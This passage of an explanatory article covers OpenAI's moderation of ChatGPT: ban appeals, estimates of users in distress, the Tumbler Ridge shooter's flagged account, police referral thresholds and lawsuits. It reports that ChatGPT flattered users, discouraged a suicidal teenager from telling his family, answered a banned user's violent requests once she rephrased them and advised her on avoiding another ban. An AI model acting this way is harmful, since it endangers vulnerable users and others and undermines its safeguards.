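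OpenAI also lists user reports by the violation the user alleged, even if the moderator found a different one or none. For response times, it combines the medians of subcategories without weighting them, so a subcategory with two reports affects the result as much as one with 2,000. None of this is improper, and OpenAI discloses it, but it makes the totals a poor guide to how many people lost access or how quickly moderators responded.

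OpenAI received no orders from EU governments under the Act in 2025, either to act against illegal content or to provide information, so its moderation in the EU started with its own detection or with reports from users and outside organisations.

Human moderators train on the usage policies, according to the 2024 report. Internal experts regularly review their decisions and give more training when they see a pattern of mistakes. Other staff periodically check samples of automated decisions. Users can challenge a decision through OpenAI's complaints process, and the Act also provides for settling disputes out of court.

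### Wrongful bans and appeals

When OpenAI warns a user or suspends or closes an account, it emails the user a notice with an appeal link. Users who can't open the email can appeal a warning or closure through an online form, and those who never received it have to contact customer support. On its help page, OpenAI asks users for their ID and an explanation of why the decision was a mistake. It doesn't guarantee that a review will restore the account.

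Users may find that explanation difficult to write because, after a warning about child abuse material, ChatGPT hides the conversation and they can't reopen it. There are good reasons to hide it, but a person who has done nothing wrong then has to explain a message from memory, perhaps without knowing which one was flagged.

A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, gives an unverified example of how a mistake might happen. The user, who said they used ChatGPT only for coding, had built a bot to moderate a Discord server. They suspected that the bot's instructions, which told it to delete child abuse material, had triggered the ban. The suspension email mentioned an earlier warning, but the user couldn't find one.

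OpenAI can undo a technical fault much faster than it can settle such a dispute. On June 5, 2026, at 1:26 p.m. UTC, it began investigating problems with logging in and with Codex. Almost two hours later it announced that an issue had caused it to suspend some accounts by mistake, according to a copy of the notice in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026). Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) records that OpenAI had restored access and emailed the people affected by 4:09 p.m., and lists the incident's severity as "minor".

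It is unclear how many people lost access that day. Because a single fault had affected many accounts at once, OpenAI could reverse all the suspensions together. But when a reviewer misreads one person's conversation, the mistake doesn't appear on a status page, and OpenAI may never learn of it unless that person appeals.

The error rate for bans is unknown. OpenAI's EU report for 2024 didn't give one, and the cover letter for 2025 mentions only safeguards to reduce "erroneous or disproportionate outcomes". Successful appeals would be a poor measure of it. Suppose OpenAI bans 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake. Forty of those 100 appeal, along with 60 people who did break the rules, and OpenAI reverses 30 of the mistaken bans. It has then granted 30% of the appeals and reversed 3% of the bans, but 10% of the bans were mistakes.

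To estimate the true rate, OpenAI could take a random sample of bans and have a second reviewer judge each case without seeing the first decision. Its staff already recheck samples of automated decisions, so OpenAI would mostly need to apply the same method to bans and publish the result.

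## Chats about violence and self-harm

For more than two years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not for users in distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported this in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

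The moderation classifiers scored text for self-harm, but the usual warning or blocked reply is suited to people who encourage others to hurt themselves. Someone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts has usually broken no rule, so a warning about the usage policies is a poor response.

OpenAI knew about the risk. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested how the company's language model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the Times that some of the later harm had been foreseen.

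In March 2025, Sam Altman and other leaders began getting strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails put the new behaviour "on our radar". OpenAI withdrew a flattering GPT-4o update in April, but the March version it restored was also too eager to please, according to the Times.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a teenager in California, had been talking to ChatGPT about suicide since March 2025 and took his own life in April. The chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Cases reported in a newspaper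 can't show how common such crises are. Finding that out required examining the conversations.

### How many users show signs of distress

After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI used a statistical sample to estimate how many ChatGPT users had sensitive conversations. It published the results in October in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In the table below, psychosis means losing touch with reality, and mania is a state of abnormally high energy and mood. The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, ChatGPT's approximate total at the time.

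| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. If the same shares held among the 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, about 1.8 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning, and about 840,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania.

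All these numbers are rough. OpenAI called them an initial analysis that might "change materially" and gave no margin of error. With shares this small, an error of 0.05 percentage points would add or remove 400,000 people. The counts also include some false positives. Later estimates may not be comparable because the company keeps changing its definitions.

The estimates also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because many people are already in distress when they open it. According to a National Alliance on Mental Illness figure cited by Platformer, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That makes the presence of such users unsurprising, but it is a yearly rate for one age group, so it doesn't suggest that OpenAI's weekly 0.15% is too low. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might still be understating the risk. Studies have suggested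 that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking, and constant validation could affect some of them long before they show signs of psychosis.

### Changes to replies, review and alerts

OpenAI changed the model first. GPT-5's replies were less flattering and challenged users' delusions. In September 2025, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the company began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which applied safety guidelines more consistently. More than 170 clinicians then helped with an October update. Their work included writing ideal answers and rating the model's replies.

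On a set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the October model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory replies on this subject had fallen by 65% in real traffic. The company set the standard and did most of the measuring itself, but clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o also found that it gave about half as many undesirable answers. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of ratings.

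Long conversations were harder to handle. Nina Vasan, who directs a Stanford lab that tested GPT-5 that October, praised its specific advice but said it couldn't pick up harmful patterns over many exchanges. OpenAI reported more than 95% reliability in its own tests of long conversations. In 2026 it trained ChatGPT to consider warning signs from separate conversations.

By November 2025 OpenAI was also searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. In August it had said that it would not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, and if software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parents without showing them the conversation. In April 2026 it was also preparing a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact to be notified.

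ChatGPT's alerts to parents don't seem to work reliably. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, tested ChatGPT's version for teenagers after its launch in August 2026. Testers spent up to an hour discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on new accounts linked to parents, and no parent got an alert. Alerts did arrive for older accounts with weeks of similar conversations, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'*. OpenAI told WHYY that the testing did not reflect how the safeguards work in practice (*Report says new ChatGPT teen mode poses 'unacceptable risk' to youth safety*). Requiring a longer history before sending an alert would reduce false alarms, but a teenager in an acute crisis could come to harm before the alert is sent.

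### The account that OpenAI banned in June 2025

OpenAI was already willing to tell the police about users who threatened other people. In June 2025 it had to decide whether to report Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia.

Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. An automated system flagged her account, and people reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the usage policies and whether to alert the police. About a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought her messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to contact the authorities, but the leaders decided against it, according to The Standard's summary of the Journal's report. OpenAI closed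 the account without telling anyone outside the company.

On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Standard's date of February 12 for the attack can't be right, because the gaming platform Roblox deleted the shooter's account on February 11, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*.

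OpenAI contacted Canada's national police, the RCMP, after the attack. On February 26, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in June 2025. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since consulted experts in mental health, behaviour and policing and made its criteria more flexible. A user no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to identify a risk. O'Leary added that OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria.

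The letter dates the work with experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI had probably started to loosen the criteria before the attack. It could then have applied the new criteria to the accounts it had recently banned for violence, but O'Leary doesn't mention any such review.

The word "imminent" also caused trouble. The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so the reviewers were correct that it was not imminent. Under a rule that requires imminence, the company will miss people whose plans develop slowly, particularly if it has just closed the account through which it was watching them. The new criteria accept weaker evidence, but OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still describes the test as an "imminent and credible" risk.

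What the reviewers saw remains in dispute. According to a lawsuit quoted in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the automated system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", though that label alone does not establish what the chats contained. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports that Van Rootselaar later told ChatGPT she had named a real shopping mall as the target and herself as the attacker, while claiming that none of it was serious. If that is accurate, the reviewers had at least one of the details that the old criteria apparently looked for.

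### How a banned user came back

Van Rootselaar made those remarks on another ChatGPT account, which she used after the ban until the day of the attack. Mother Jones reviewed material from her history and spoke to three people with knowledge of the case. It reports that she used the account to dwell on violence for eight months. ChatGPT refused some requests but answered after she repeated or changed them, and it advised her on how to avoid another ban.

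OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, including people banned for violence. It failed here. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the other account only after the shooter's name became public, which suggests that the name helped OpenAI make the connection. An automatic check on names alone would also stop many innocent people who share one, so a company would normally need to combine several signals, such as contact details and devices. Even then, stricter matching catches more siblings and classmates who use the same computer, and it requires keeping data about people after banning them.

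Better matching would have solved only part of the problem. OpenAI's classifiers could have flagged the new account's conversations, as they had in June, even if the company did not know who owned the account. O'Leary promised to improve detection of returning users and to periodically reassess the thresholds at which automated systems flag possible violence. In April OpenAI added that when it bans someone, it may also close that person's other accounts.

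The model's refusals were a separate weakness that OpenAI had not fixed by then. When a Mother Jones reporter pretended to plan a mass shooting that same month, ChatGPT refused only sporadically and gave the reporter an alarming amount of help.

### When to tell the police

The best argument for referring more users to the police is that officers may know things OpenAI doesn't. Police had been in contact with Van Rootselaar several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. A reviewer in San Francisco saw several days of violent writing, which an officer who also knew her history might have judged differently. A call in June would have given the police a reason to look at her again, though nobody can say it would have prevented the attack, especially as they already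 knew her and she still had months to change her plans.

OpenAI's main argument for a high threshold was that too many referrals can cause harm. After the attack, the company said that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. The person may have done nothing except write a violent story. Mistaken referrals are less visible than a missed attack, and a company that fears lawsuits over missed attacks has a strong incentive to make more mistaken referrals.

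Privacy is a broader objection, because OpenAI can't find the rare dangerous user without inspecting everyone else's conversations. In *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), the Dominican Republic Post's copy of an Al Jazeera article, American civil liberties lawyer Jenin Younes said that forcing companies to build a surveillance system was "probably a bridge too far". She also found it hard to dismiss the concern that AI gives people information that could help them commit mass violence. Her objection applies most strongly to companies that don't already screen chats. OpenAI does, so the remaining privacy question is what it may do with what it finds.

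Some users may also stop seeking help. A man who is frightened by his own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot before he tells a doctor, and ChatGPT can try to calm him and suggest where to go. If he expects to be reported to the police, he may say nothing or move to a chatbot that doesn't monitor conversations. This effect is hard to measure because people who stay silent leave no record. OpenAI evidently took a similar worry about self-harm chats seriously, since it ruled out police referrals for them in 2025. Violence justifies a lower bar for breaking a confidence because other people's lives are at risk, but that doesn't determine how low the bar should be.

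On balance, the June 2025 threshold looks too high. OpenAI's staff were divided, the messages continued for days, and the company now says it would make the call. But a single terrible outcome is weak evidence for a general rule, and the case for a much lower threshold depends on how well anyone can predict which users will act.

### Why violence is hard to predict

Reviewers can usually tell whether a message describes violence, but predicting whether its author will commit any is much harder, partly because there are so few examples to learn from. Developers can train a classifier on thousands of labelled texts about violence, but mass shootings are far rarer, and only some of the attackers leave a chat history. As a result, neither software nor experts have much basis for telling which conversations will be followed by an attack.

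Reviewers also rarely find out whether they were right. If OpenAI refers a user to the police and nothing happens, the police may have prevented an attack, or the user may never have intended one. If it only bans the user, it usually learns nothing more about them. The clearest feedback comes after a disaster, and it reveals only cases where the company did too little.

Hindsight also makes the decision harder to judge, because anyone who reads the June 2025 messages now knows what happened in February. A fair test would compare the account with every other one that looked as alarming at the time. Mother Jones, citing the Journal, reports that a group of OpenAI's leaders met that summer to examine about ten cases. The decision would be easier to understand if most of those users did nothing violent, and would look much worse if several did.

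Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at the University of Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot "reliably" tell a purely hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm. People have the same trouble, for example when someone may be joking. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, told San Francisco police about a user who claimed to have a rifle and to have the company's chief executive "in his sights". The man said he was joking, and the police neither detained nor charged him. Anthropic could hardly have ignored the message, and the police could check it in a way the company couldn't.

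Because prediction is this poor, much depends on what police do after a referral. An officer who checks a name against existing records does little harm if the concern proves false, whereas an armed visit may do a lot. In the letter, O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian police so that information would reach them quickly. This should speed up referrals, but it doesn't determine how police respond to them.

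OpenAI has also added measures that don't involve calling the police. On October 30, 2026, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat when someone appears to fixate on violence, and that OpenAI might pause the account after several such chats. CNA reports in *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and give teenagers less practical information about weapons. Since July, the company has told parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account for violence. Such an alert might have reached Van Rootselaar's mother, but only if the two had linked their accounts and OpenAI had treated Van Rootselaar as a minor.

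### Lawsuits and Canadian inquiries

Fortune (2026) reported that Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge in a letter in April 2026. By then, families were starting to sue OpenAI. Thirty more plaintiffs later joined them, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI's leaders knew the shooter was planning an attack and that ChatGPT deepened her fixation on violence. OpenAI denies the allegations.

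British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on September 21. The province wants money for the recovery, including a replacement school, and a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province alleges, citing whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who recommended calling the police.

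OpenAI has resisted handing over or publishing records. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's attorney general, said the company had refused to share the shooter's chats with the government. The province's privacy commissioner opened an investigation in June into how ChatGPT used personal information, including whether its responses could influence behaviour. In September the commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents. OpenAI has asked a court to review that order, according to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

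On December 3, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, refused to keep the chat logs sealed and allowed only narrow redactions of material such as tactical advice. Corley wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". OpenAI had argued that a US law against disclosing electronic communications protected the logs but failed to show that the law applied to ChatGPT, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). If other courts agree, the privacy of a conversation will depend more on OpenAI's own policies than many users probably assume.

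New Canadian law is less certain. After her party lost power in November, Sharma urged the incoming premier, Lorne Doerkson, to continue the lawsuit and keep pressing the federal government for AI-related changes to the Criminal Code, CityNews reported in *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). In the United States, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express.

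### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or roughly one for every six million of its about 1.2 billion weekly users in September. It gave no figure for an earlier quarter, so it is unclear how much the looser criteria increased referrals. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI also gave no breakdown by country or outcome.

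In the first half of 2026, governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for the content of users' accounts and 28 emergency requests. So OpenAI now appears to contact the police about users more often than governments ask it for what users wrote.

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. Rijo (2026) writes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that police held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. Those dates put his arrest around June 20, so the referral came before the quarter OpenAI was describing.

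The farmer's lawyer says he is innocent and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the objection is serious, because the replies would help to show what he meant and whether ChatGPT had encouraged him.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. OpenAI has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends. The most useful figures would be the number of cases that reviewers considered but did not refer, and the number of referrals in which the police found a real threat. For the second figure, the police would have to tell OpenAI what they found, and they may not always do so.
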